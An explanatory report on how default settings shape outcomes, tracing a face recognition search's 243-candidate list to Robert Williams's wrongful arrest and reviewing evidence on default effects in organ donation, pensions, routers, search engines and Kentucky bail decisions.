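# Default settings as a source of harm in automated decision systems

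## What a default setting is and how it can cause harm

A default setting is the value or behaviour that a system uses when nobody chooses another. A new phone comes with a ringtone, a screen brightness and a set of apps that may send notifications, and the owner has to change whatever does not suit. Bloomberg View's *Don't Underrate the Power of the Default Option* (2017) lists phones alongside American pension plans, which keep deducting contributions from a worker's pay until the worker stops them.

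Police software also has defaults. The FBI's face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with the bureau's collection of mugshots. It returns 20 possible matches unless the officer asks for a different number between 2 and 50, according to *FBI Face Recognition Technology* (2016), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency. Whoever chose 20 therefore decided how many possible suspects an officer sees whenever the officer doesn't change the number.

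Many people leave default settings unchanged. The default effect is the increase in the share of people who end up with an option because it is the default. Researchers attribute it to implied endorsement, cognitive bias and effort. People may read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. They may treat it as the starting point, so that leaving it feels like a loss, or not notice that they have a choice. Finding, understanding and changing a setting also takes time, skill and thought. The strength of the effect varies a lot. People rarely change "sticky" defaults but quickly abandon "slippery" ones, often because someone gains from the change. Willis (2014), a law professor writing about online tracking, expected a default that permits tracking to stick too well and one that forbids it to slip.

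Recommendations, active choices and fixed limits can be mistaken for defaults. A recommendation has no effect until somebody follows it, and it can differ from the default. Amazon Rekognition's default threshold was 80 per cent, which was lower than the level Amazon publicly urged police to use. An active choice is a design with no default, in which the user must choose before continuing. The FBI search would work that way if it did not run until the officer had typed a number. A fixed limit is a setting that the agency or operator cannot change, or can change only within a set range. Examples are the range from 2 to 50 and the FBI's decision to let police search only its criminal photographs, and not the ones that people submitted for jobs, licences or immigration papers.

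### Vendor, agency, operator

In a police system, a default can come from the vendor (the company that makes the product), the agency (the police force or other body that configures it), or the operator (the person who uses it on a case).

The vendor sets the default in the code. According to *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023), face recognition vendors typically recommend a cut-off score to suit the customer's accuracy needs, and they usually supply a filter that rejects photographs too poor to search. King, who researches face recognition at the Florida Institute of Technology, wrote the report for the lawyers of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested.

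The agency adds its own settings when it installs the software. It can adjust the photo filter, or turn it off by setting it to zero. It also decides what sort of list a search returns. *About-Face*, a report by the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, describes how Amazon and the police in Washington County, Oregon, developed a search that showed the best matches however weak they were. An officer who joins the force a year later would see this as the way the software works.

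Operators also have habits that nobody writes down. Michigan officials told GAO that they always asked the FBI for 50 faces, because with a poor photograph the right person is more likely to fall outside the top 10 or 20. The reason is sensible, but a choice that people always make the same way works much like a default setting. In an account of a Michigan search from 2019, King described the FBI system as one that "either returns 50 candidate matches or 0". The FBI may have changed its own setting, but the simpler explanation is that a habit had come to look like a property of the system.

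### Searching for a stranger's face

Police often have a picture of someone whose name they do not know, such as a frame from a shop's camera. Face recognition software compares this picture, called the probe image, with a gallery of stored faces, which may be a set of mugshots or a whole state's driving licence photographs. It finds the face in the probe image, turns the features into a string of numbers called a template, and compares that template with the ones it has already made for the gallery.

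Each comparison gives a similarity score, which is higher when the algorithm measures the two faces as more alike. The score is not the probability that the faces belong to the same person. King warns that no universal score counts as a match, because each algorithm has its own mathematics and range. A score of 0.8 in one product may mean something quite different in another.

The search returns a candidate list of stored faces ranked by similarity score. The system leaves out any face that scores below the match threshold. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, some live police systems use a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

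In an example with invented scores, police run two searches of a gallery of ten people, A to J. The first uses a picture of D, who is in the gallery. The second uses a picture of a stranger who is not, so any face it returns will be wrong.

| Stored face | Score when the probe shows D | Score when the probe shows a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.52 |
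| D | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| F | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| G | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| I | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| J | 0.35 | 0.49 |

With the threshold at 0.90, both searches return nothing. That is correct for the stranger, but the system has missed D, which is a false negative. At 0.80, the search for D returns only D, but the search for the stranger returns E, an innocent person who looks a bit like the stranger. E is a false positive. At 0.70, the police also get G and C when they search for D, and H when they search for the stranger.

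No threshold in between fixes this. E scores 0.86 against the stranger while D scores only 0.83 against D's own picture, so any threshold low enough to find D also returns E. Real systems have the same overlap, and King explains that a blurred or dark probe makes it worse by lowering the scores of true matches towards those of the best false ones. A better photograph or algorithm can separate the scores of true and false matches, but moving the threshold only gives the police more of one error and fewer of the other.

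Two rates summarise performance over many searches. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody. Both rates fall as the threshold rises. In the toy example, both are 100 per cent at a threshold of 0.80 and zero at 0.90.

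A published rate depends on what it is a share of. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts from live face recognition cameras in 2024–25, and 2,067 of them were correct. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003 per cent, which must be a share of all the faces the cameras scanned. As a share of the alerts, the ten errors come to about half a per cent.

Some investigative searches use no threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of the closest faces, however poor the matches. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), from the US standards agency NIST, labels a threshold of zero "investigation" and anything above zero "identification". If the police ask the toy system for its top three, the search for the stranger returns E, H and F, and F scores only 0.61. In a passage that King quotes, NIST puts the FPIR of such a system at 100 per cent, because a search for someone outside the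 gallery still returns candidates. An agency that chooses this kind of list relies on a person to reject the wrong faces.

### From a setting to an arrest

Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 was the first publicly reported case in which a false face match led police to arrest the wrong person, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the campaigning legal organisation that represented him. The setting led to the arrest through a search output, an operator's reading of it and a series of police actions, and somebody could have stopped the process at nearly every point.

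In October 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. City police sent stills from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst searched a gallery of about 49 million images in March 2019. State police staff testified that each of their two matching engines returned either 243 candidates or none. The poor-quality probe image showed a shadowed face under a baseball cap, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes by King's estimate. Vendors had told him that some could manage with about 35 if everything else was nearly ideal. King argues that a quality filter should reject images like this, and that a score high enough for a positive identification was unlikely at that resolution. The state police could have imposed a strict filter or a high threshold, and either would probably have stopped the case at this stage.

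The output was two lists of 243 faces. Williams ranked ninth on one of them, through a photograph from an expired licence. His current licence photograph was in the same gallery but did not come up. The other engine did not list him, and the FBI's search returned nobody. Together, these results were weak evidence against him and possibly evidence in his favour. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that when a person's other stored photographs fail to rank near the top, the probe may show someone who is not in the gallery at all. A vendor could design a display that shows analysts such disagreements.

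The analyst then picked Williams out by eye. She rated the probe image "poor" and recorded eight features, including the hairline, ears and jaw, as obstructed or not visible, but still put him forward. Her supervisor approved the finding four minutes after receiving it. Either of them could have stopped the process. Automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants, could explain why neither did, but so could haste or routine. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites a media investigation reporting that some officers go further and call an unverified result a "100% match".

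Even careful human reviewers catch only some of a face recognition algorithm's false matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained people pairs of different faces that commercial algorithms had scored as alike, mixed with some true pairs. At loose thresholds, where an algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people, reviewers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches. At the strictest thresholds, where it wrongly matches between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21 per cent. They also rejected a third of the true pairs. Trained examiners would probably do better, but the test conditions were favourable, with sharp passport-style photographs and no information about the algorithm's decision. A strict threshold still results in fewer accepted false matches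 overall because the algorithm makes far fewer of them, but those that remain are close lookalikes, which are the hardest for reviewers to catch.

Detroit's crime intelligence unit passed the lead to the detective without comparing the faces itself, although the report carried a warning in bold letters at the top. In July 2019 the department put a photograph of Williams in a six-person lineup and showed it to a representative of the shop's security contractor, who had seen the thief only in the same footage. The representative chose Williams. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives the plaintiff's side, alleges that a basic check of his whereabouts would have shown that he was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft. It also alleges that the detective's warrant application left out facts that would have alerted the magistrate to problems with the case. If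 both claims are true, the detective could have stopped the case, and the magistrate lacked the information needed to stop it.

A lineup held after a face search is not entirely fresh evidence, because it partly repeats the search. Argueta and colleagues had 104 participants learn a face and then look for it in lineups where the search's best wrong match had replaced the real person. Participants picked that match about 8 per cent of the time when it came from a gallery of 500 images, about as often with 5,000 images, and 20 per cent of the time with 24,000. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, because the experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men. The effect probably does, because searching more faces turns up a closer lookalike, and Michigan's gallery was some two thousand times larger than the biggest in the experiment. Rules can reduce this risk. Police may not act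 on the FBI's search results alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) explains, and Indiana now forbids a lineup after a face match unless other evidence points to the suspect.

Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. Within days the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video. Anyone who handled the lead could have compared the two men ten months earlier. Williams could not have stopped any of it, since police do not ask people in a licence database for permission before searching it. Detroit later agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

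### Why a default is not an ordinary design flaw

The list of 243 was not a bug that engineers would have recognized and the vendor would have fixed, as attaching the wrong name to a photograph would have been. Michigan officials gave GAO a decent argument for long lists when they discussed poor photographs. An investigator who can easily discard wrong faces is usually better off with a longer list. The harm falls on people who don't use the system but happen to resemble a thief, and it falls unevenly. King's research group found that African American faces received higher scores than white faces, both when the paired photographs showed the same person and when they showed different people, so a single threshold produces more false matches among African Americans.

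It is also hard to find anyone who feels they chose the setting. In testimony, the state police staff described 243 as the number the engines return. The analyst used the list as it was given to her, and the detective saw only one name from it.

This makes it easy to shift blame. After the arrest, Congresswoman Rashida Tlaib called the technology broken, while Detroit's mayor, Mike Duggan, blamed poor policing and compared the case to a detective mishandling DNA, as WDET's *Duggan Defends Facial Recognition Tech After Detroit Police Misidentify Black Man* reported. Duggan was right that ordinary police work would have cleared Williams. But a setting that always returns a face makes every case depend on that work, and Edakoth and colleagues' reviewers missed a fifth of the hardest errors in good conditions. Responsibility is no clearer between vendor and agency. POGO points out that the police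 control the threshold, but that a large vendor has an outsized influence on how they use it.

The lawsuit named the detective, the city and its police chief, none of whom had run the search. Detroit police said in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) that officers had only general policies to go by at the time, and that the department had since written a face recognition policy requiring three independent sign-offs. According to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, the settlement bars the city's police from making an arrest or holding a lineup based on a face match alone, and a court can enforce it for four years. The settlement does not bind the Michigan State Police, which owned the system that returned 243 faces and was not a defendant.

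## How strongly defaults shape personal choices

Researchers have mostly studied the default effect in people's decisions about their own affairs, such as insurance, organ donation and pensions. These decisions differ greatly from the Michigan analyst's work with lists of 243 faces, but they show how strongly a default can influence a choice. In several cases, though, later research found a smaller effect than first reported.

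One early example came from American car insurance. In New Jersey, the default was a cheap policy, and drivers could pay extra for a fuller right to sue after an accident. In Pennsylvania, the default included that right, and drivers could give it up for a lower premium. In research from 1993, 75 per cent of Pennsylvania drivers paid for the fuller right, compared with 20 per cent of New Jersey drivers, according to the review of early studies in *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023).

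### Organ donors and pension savers

In the best-known study of defaults, from 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up (opt-in), and another read that residents were donors unless they withdrew (opt-out). The rest had to choose without a default. Changing the default answer took one click. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar and colleagues put the same question to a much larger American sample.

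| Share agreeing to be a donor | Johnson and Goldstein, 2003 (161 people) | Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2023 (1,446 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in default | 42% | 62.5% |
| Active choice | 79% | 69.7% |
| Opt-out default | 82% | 73.5% |

In the 2003 experiment, people agreed about as often under an opt-out default as with no default, so nearly all of the 40-point gap between opt-out and opt-in came from the opt-in default lowering consent. The repeat experiment found an 11-point gap, with the no-default group in between. The odds of agreeing were 5.9 times as high under opt-out as under opt-in in the first experiment and 1.7 times as high in the second. The second estimate deserves more weight because its groups were about nine times as large.

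Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated an experiment from 2002, in which people who had filled in a health questionnaire were more likely to accept notices of further surveys when the form had acceptance preselected. This time 60.5 per cent accepted under opt-out and 61.1 per cent under opt-in. The wording had a much larger effect. About 92 per cent agreed when the option read "Notify me", and 29 per cent when it read "Do NOT notify me". The form's design may explain why the default had no apparent effect. After a question about whether people would be interested in notices, "Do NOT notify me" was printed above the answers yes and no, so a "yes" could mean either thing. The result is little evidence about defaults in general, but it suggests that a confusing label can outweigh a default's effect.

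Johnson and Goldstein also compared real consent to organ donation in eleven European countries. In the four opt-in countries, between 4 and 28 per cent of people had signed up. In the seven opt-out countries, between 86 and almost 100 per cent had not withdrawn. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) gives the averages as about 15 and 98 per cent. The Netherlands, an opt-in country of 15.8 million people, had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, but the consent rate did not change.

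This gap is wider than the one in the experiment. Johnson and Goldstein thought effort helped to explain it, since leaving a national default took forms, phone calls or letters. But the comparison is imperfect because countries differ in religion, medicine and much else besides their consent law, and because opt-out countries count people who have never heard of the register as consenting.

Pensions allowed a closer comparison, because a single employer changed its default. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that began to enrol new staff automatically in its 401(k) plan, a workplace pension account. Earlier recruits had needed to sign up, while the new staff were enrolled unless they chose to leave. A chapter by Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues reported that, fifteen months after the change, participation was 48 percentage points higher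 among newly hired employees and 11 points higher across the company.

Many of the workers whom the company enrolled automatically also kept its preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier recruits had chosen. So the default that brought people into the plan also determined how much many of them saved and where the money was invested, which participation rates alone would not show.

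### The average effect and its spread

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results from 55 studies with 73,675 participants. Every study compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. The average effect of the default was d = 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary, so that studies of very different things can be compared. When people choose an amount, such as a sum to invest, a d of 0.68 means that the average person in the opt-out group chose a larger amount than about three-quarters of the opt-in group. When people say yes or no, researchers calculate d from the shares who say yes under opt-out (p₁) and opt-in (p₂), using the formula d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. If a third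 of people say yes under opt-in, a d of 0.68 means that two-thirds say yes under opt-out. The 2003 organ donor experiment has a d of about 0.86, and its repeat has a d of about 0.24.

In the yes-or-no studies, the opt-out version raised the share of people choosing the option by an average of 27 percentage points, such as from 40 to 67 percent. A summary published by Columbia Business School describes this as people choosing the preselected option "27 percent more often", which would be a rise from 40 to only about 51 percent.

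Individual results varied widely. Of the 58 sets, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed none, and two showed the reverse. *The Nudge Effect of Default Option Settings* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes some defaults that backfired. In one study, parents were more likely to agree to have their children vaccinated under opt-in, and in another, making a colonoscopy the default reduced the number of patients who had one.

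The interval from 0.53 to 0.83 is therefore a poor forecast for any single use. It describes the average over all the studies, and it would narrow as more studies came in, however much they disagreed. Jachimowicz and colleagues calculated that about 98 per cent of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies. Their interval implies a rough standard deviation of nearly 0.6 between settings, so about two-thirds of settings would have an effect somewhere between 0.1 and 1.3. If a third of people would say yes under opt-in, 38 per cent would say yes under opt-out at the low end of that range, and about 91 per cent at the high end.

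Jachimowicz and colleagues could explain little of this spread, even after accounting for the type of choice, how the default was perceived and how the study was run. Defaults had larger effects on purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, and they worked better when they looked like advice or the status quo. There was no detectable difference between laboratory and field studies, or between online and paper ones.

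Zhao and colleagues' meta-analysis of 92 studies with 112,212 participants found an effect of d = 0.59 (interval 0.47 to 0.71), with just as much variation. It is only partly independent, since it covers many of the same years and the same literature. Effects were weaker in Eastern countries than in Western ones, although few of the studies came from the East.

Both averages measure the difference between opposite defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out comparisons between a default and an active choice, where the difference can be much smaller. In the repeat of the organ donor experiment, the opt-out default raised consent only 4 points above the rate among people who had to choose for themselves.

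### Publication bias

Studies with clear results are more likely to be published than studies that find nothing, and a small study gets a clear result only when the measured gap happens to be large. If Johnson and Goldstein split their 161 participants evenly into three groups, each group had about 54 people. With groups of that size, a gap must be roughly 19 percentage points to be significant on the usual statistical test. The larger replication found a gap of 11 points. Most small studies would miss an 11-point effect, and the few that detected it would overestimate it. The average effect across published studies can therefore be too high even if every researcher was honest.

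Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this bias and found hints of the opposite. They used trim-and-fill, which checks whether results scatter evenly around the average and adds imaginary studies where some seem to be missing. It added eight studies with large effects, raising the average to 0.80. They suggested that researchers may not bother to report yet another strong default effect. Uneven scatter could also come from real differences between settings, and they advised caution because the results varied so much. Zhao and colleagues got a similar upward correction, to 0.74, after excluding work that had not been peer reviewed.

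In 2022 researchers applied stricter tests to nudges in general. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or relying on money, and a default is one kind. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Mertens and colleagues had pooled 447 nudge effects and reported an average of d = 0.43. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged moderate publication bias, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that properly correcting for it left no evidence that nudges worked. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also disagreed with Mertens and colleagues' reading of the data.

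The corrected averages in the two replies were 0.04 and −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Szaszi and colleagues used a selection model, which estimates how much less likely insignificant results are to be published and adjusts the average for the results that are probably missing. Maier and colleagues averaged over several models, including a very similar one.

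Although the average effect of nudges was near zero, Maier and colleagues found that effects varied in nearly every category they examined. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* (2022) quotes their conclusion that "some nudges might be effective". Data Colada criticised averaging such different studies at all. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the differences between studies were an important issue.

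Data Colada's criticism matters most to anyone setting a default, because the 447 effects cover many techniques and defaults tend to be among the stronger ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues compared their average default effect of 0.68 with averages of 0.23 for nudges towards healthy eating, such as smaller plates, and 0.32 for telling households how their energy use compares with other people's. Publication bias is an unlikely explanation for some findings of a default effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data and had enough participants to detect a modest effect. At one company, a 48-point jump in pension participation was too large to be due to chance.

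It still makes sense to discount the published averages. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared published trials with those run by American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government. The published effects were larger, and the large-scale trials produced smaller effects than experts had forecast, as Chandrashekar and colleagues report. Defaults already looked weaker for environmental choices than elsewhere. More recently, after correcting for publication bias, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that behavioural interventions without incentives effectively mitigate climate change. Their analysis covers behavioural interventions in general, so it lowers expectations for green defaults without settling whether they work.

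### When the choice changes but the outcome does not

In Johnson and Goldstein's data, consent was about 80 percentage points higher in opt-out countries, but donation rates were only slightly higher. After controlling for transplant services, education and religion, they estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in for 1991 to 2001, a difference of about 16 per cent. Besides consent, a transplant requires trained hospital staff and a way of matching donors to patients, and in many countries doctors still ask the family.

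Dallacker and colleagues compared each country with itself before and after it changed its law, which avoids the problem of differences between countries. Only five of the 39 opt-out countries had usable records: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had switched before reliable figures began, and in some, doctors had been presuming consent long before the law did. In the five, the odds of donation rose by about 2.7 per cent a year under either default. The switch to opt-out came with a 1.7 per cent fall in the odds, though the data fit anything from a rise of 3.5 per cent to a fall of 6.6 per cent. They also checked whether donations began to climb faster after the switch, in case the new default needed time to work, and found no sign that they did. Five countries is a small sample, and the average could hide a success in one of them.

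A larger study, *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025), compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2005 and 2021 with 18 that kept opt-in. The result for deceased donors was similar, with a rise of 1.2 per million people that could easily be due to chance. But living donors, such as people who give a kidney, fell by 4.6 per million, or 29 per cent.

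Güntürkün and colleagues then looked for an explanation with a survey and three experiments. People under an opt-out default were more likely to think there were already enough organs, and this belief made them less willing to be living donors for a friend or a stranger. The estimate for living donors has a wide margin of error. Three of the six countries also switched between May 2020 and March 2021, during the pandemic, which may not have affected the comparison countries in the same way.

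*Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of earlier research, is more favourable to opt-out laws. It associates them with higher rates of consent, donation and transplantation, but also describes the default as one factor among many and calls for spending on the hospital services that recover organs. Dallacker and colleagues similarly say that a new default is unlikely to help without investment in healthcare, public information and attention to relatives' concerns.

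Default consent may also carry less weight than deliberate consent. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite figures from New England for 2010 to 2012, when donors there had to register themselves. Among brain-dead patients whose organs were medically suitable, doctors recovered organs 33 to 44 percentage points more often if the patient had registered. Some of that gap must come from families who share the patient's views. Still, a registration gives relatives more evidence of what the person wanted than the absence of an objection does.

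Pension defaults lost much of their effect over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Methods like those of the early studies, which relied on first-year contributions, gave an increase in saving of 2.6 per cent of income. A fuller calculation gave 0.6 per cent, which is $300 a year instead of $1,300 for a worker earning $50,000.

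Part of the difference disappeared because workers without the default raised their contributions on their own. People also changed jobs, often before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions. When they left, they cashed out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts.

Workers also accepted automatic increases in their pension contributions much less often than early research had suggested. An earlier study put acceptance at about 85 per cent, but its data mostly ended before the first increase was due, so it could count only the people who had cancelled in advance. Choi and colleagues checked whether contributions actually went up in 21 pension plans, and found that 43 per cent of workers accepted the first increase, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third.

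Other records suggest that defaults have a stronger effect. In plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, acceptance of automatic increases was still about 60 per cent after three years. Using Vanguard's rates added 0.4 per cent of income to the estimate for the firms with automatic increases, but it remained far below the early figures. In Britain, opt-outs did not rise significantly as the minimum pension contribution went from 2 to 5 and then 8 per cent of income, although employees who left also gave up a growing contribution from their employer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nine firms may not represent the whole country. Automatic enrolment did increase saving in their study, but the first-year effect was more than four times the lasting one.

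### What a designer may assume

A designer can reasonably assume that a default will move some people towards the preset option, but predicting the size of the shift from published results is much riskier. A designer who expects the average shift of 27 percentage points might see 5 or 50. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that people who design choices often misjudge how strong a default will be, and they advise testing each use.

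Until there is a test, it is safer for designers to assume that nearly everyone will keep a default that could hurt somebody, and that many people will leave a default meant to protect somebody. Protection should therefore not depend on the default alone.

A useful test randomly assigns some people to one default and others to a different default or an active choice, with enough people in each group to detect a difference. Groups of 54 cannot reliably reveal a gap much smaller than 20 percentage points, and groups of 480 need a gap of about 6. The test also has to run long enough to include people who leave the default late, as the pension savers did when the first increase reached their pay.

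Finally, the designer has to measure the result that the default is meant to change. Suppose a police force shortens the preset candidate list in its face search from 20 faces to 5 so that fewer innocent people are investigated. The share of officers who keep the new setting is equivalent to the consent rate for organ donors. Even if that share is high, officers might respond to the shorter lists by running more searches, and the number of innocent people investigated might not fall.

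## Evidence from software users and professional operators

People usually decide about organ donation or a pension once, and for themselves. A police officer who runs face searches uses the same software week after week, and the consequences fall on other people. Studies of routers, word processors and search engines show how people handle the settings of products they use every day. Studies of judges and immigration officers show how trained staff respond when a computer's recommendation conflicts with their own judgement or their employer's wishes.

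### Routers and word processors

A home Wi-Fi router broadcasts some of its own settings, so researchers can tell whether the owner has changed them without having to ask the owner. One study used records of 400,000 routers, collected over four years, from the online database WifiMaps.com. The researchers also surveyed 1,996 routers in parts of three Chicago census tracts, chosen for their differences in income and education. They listed the factory settings of particular brands and models and counted the routers that still had them.

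Only half of the owners of the most popular brand of router had changed any settings. News reports and instruction manuals urged owners to change their passwords, network names and encryption settings, and between 28 and 57 per cent did. But when a manufacturer chose a value, between 96 and 99 per cent of routers had it. Turning encryption on at the factory will therefore lead many more customers to have encrypted networks than recommending it in the manual.

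Owners in areas with lower incomes and less education seemed less likely to change the defaults, although the data were inconclusive. If the difference is real, a bad default does the most harm to people with the least help in fixing it. A small police force with no technical staff may be in a similar position.

Writers on software often claim that fewer than 5 per cent of users change any setting. The figure comes from *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011), a short web article about an experiment in "the early days of PC computing". Spool's team asked people to find the file where Microsoft Word stored its settings and email it in. Several hundred did, and fewer than 5 per cent of them had changed any of the 150 or more settings.

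This is weak evidence. Spool gives no date, no exact number of participants and no data to check. The participants were volunteers who could all find a configuration file by hand, which suggests they were more at ease with computers than most people. Spool also reports that programmers and designers almost always changed their settings, and often changed more than 40 per cent of them. This is consistent with the overall result only if programmers and designers made up less than about a twentieth of the participants, even though they were especially likely to volunteer.

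The story also changed as people repeated it. Pixel Envy's *Why Default Settings Should Be Right* quotes a Guardian article that credits the experiment to "Microsoft researchers" who wanted to preset whatever people preferred. In Spool's account, Microsoft only answered a question afterwards. Word's automatic saving had been off by default, and users had told Spool that Microsoft must have had a reason. Spool's contacts at Microsoft found that a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros, which meant "off", expecting somebody to supply the real defaults later, and nobody had. Microsoft's own blog post about Word 2007, *Running With the Popular Crowd*, makes a vaguer claim, that "most people don't change options".

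The best direct evidence against the 5 per cent figure is also old. *User Customization of a Word Processor* (Page, Johnsgard and colleagues, 1996) studied 101 users of WordPerfect, a rival to Word. The researchers recruited people from the product's registration list without telling them that the study was about customisation, and collected their settings files after 28 days. Ninety-two per cent had changed something, and the average was nine changes. Thirty-seven per cent had changed the backup interval, a setting much like the one in Spool's story, from its default of ten minutes, mostly to save more often.

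Page and Johnsgard worked for Novell, and people who register their software and agree to a month-long study are probably keener than average. Still, their method is much better documented than Spool's, and their results make a universal 5 per cent rule untenable. About three-quarters of the users customised the button bar, which they saw all day, most often by adding buttons, while only 4 per cent customised the menus. The people who used the program most also customised it most, whereas job title and computer experience made no detectable difference. Similarly, an officer who searches faces daily might customise the screen but never open the page that holds the match threshold.

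### Search engines

Most browsers come with a search engine already chosen, and anyone can replace it in a minute or so. The US Department of Justice sued Google in 2020 in a case centred on the contracts that make Google the default. In 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that the company was a monopolist that had behaved anticompetitively. The court put Google's annual spending on default positions in browsers and Android phones at $26 billion. Google replies that people use its search engine because it is better, and that competitors are only a click away.

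Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested both explanations on 2,354 American desktop users, 96 per cent of whom did most of their searches on Google. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. One group had to choose a default search engine and then received help setting it. Only 1.2 per cent of the Google users in this group chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Of the few who started on Bing, 14 per cent chose Google.

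On that evidence, the default hardly mattered, but another group gave a very different result. The researchers offered its members $10 to make Bing their default for two days and told them nothing more after that. Of the Google users, 81 per cent accepted. They could switch back from the third day, but 66 per cent of them were still using Bing after a week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. Those still using Bing after two months made up a little over a third of everyone who received the offer.

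When the researchers asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 38 per cent said they preferred it, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or had been too lazy. Those who preferred Bing had learned this by using it. Another group was paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine. A third of those who had switched stayed with Bing, many because it was better than they had expected. On this account, Google's default position works mainly by keeping people from trying the alternative.

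Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimated that the effort of switching was negligible, but that 34 per cent of users were persistently inattentive and would not switch even when they strongly wanted to. They calculated that making Bing the default in every browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points. Users would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 each a year, because many would carry on using a search engine they disliked. A screen asking new users of Google's Chrome browser to choose a search engine would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 points. They suggest setting Bing as the default at first and asking people to choose once they have some experience of it.

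The sample was better educated and richer than the American public and was made up of people who take surveys for money, some of whom may have been unusually willing to tinker for $10. The research team had ties to both sides of the dispute, since one member had consulted for Google in litigation and three had worked at Microsoft Research. For anyone who sets defaults, the contrast between the two groups matters more than the exact figures. Designers can learn from an active choice what people think they want before trying anything else, but can learn little from it about how many people would put up with a default that somebody else had changed.

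### Kentucky's bail judges

Web users gain nothing by keeping a search engine they dislike, but professionals often have reasons to keep or reject a default that have little to do with the merits of the case. A change in Kentucky's bail law shows how strong these reasons can be.

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer calculates a risk score and phones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. The state has scored defendants in some form since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*. In 2011 the score came from a checklist of yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A total of 0 to 5 meant a low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6 to 13 a moderate risk, and 14 to 24 a high risk. The officer told the judge only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

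Under a law that took effect in June 2011, judges were to release low and moderate risk defendants without money bail unless they stated a reason for requiring it. Saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone was enough. The law favored release without money bail, but this was not a default in the strictest sense, because the judge still had to announce a decision in every case.

Judges usually overruled the recommendation to release low and moderate risk defendants without money bail, according to findings by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac published by the American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal group. The median judge released only 37 per cent of these defendants without money bail. The share who got out before trial rose from 63 to 67 per cent, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed the recommendation in every case.

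A default can change many decisions even when people override it in most cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 Kentucky cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31 per cent of low and moderate risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards the rate was about 15 percentage points higher, while the rate for high risk defendants, who had no recommendation, did not rise in the same way. The pretrial release rate in Stevenson and Doleac's figures changed much less, partly because many defendants with money bail pay it and leave jail.

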